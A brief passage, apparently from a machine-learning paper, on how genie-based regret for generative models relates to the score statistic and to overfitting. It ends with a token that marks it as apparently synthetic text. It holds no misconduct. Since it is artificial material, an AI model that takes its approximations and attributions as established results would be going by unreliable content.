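That requirement guards against overfitting differently from a VAE's fixed decoder. With $N$ training images, adding one more moves the best parameters by roughly $I^{-1}g/N$ and raises that image's log-likelihood by roughly $S_S/N$. The genie's advantage thus ranks images in nearly the same order as the score statistic, so the results of Bergamin and colleagues also roughly indicate how well a genie-based regret would work on a generative model.
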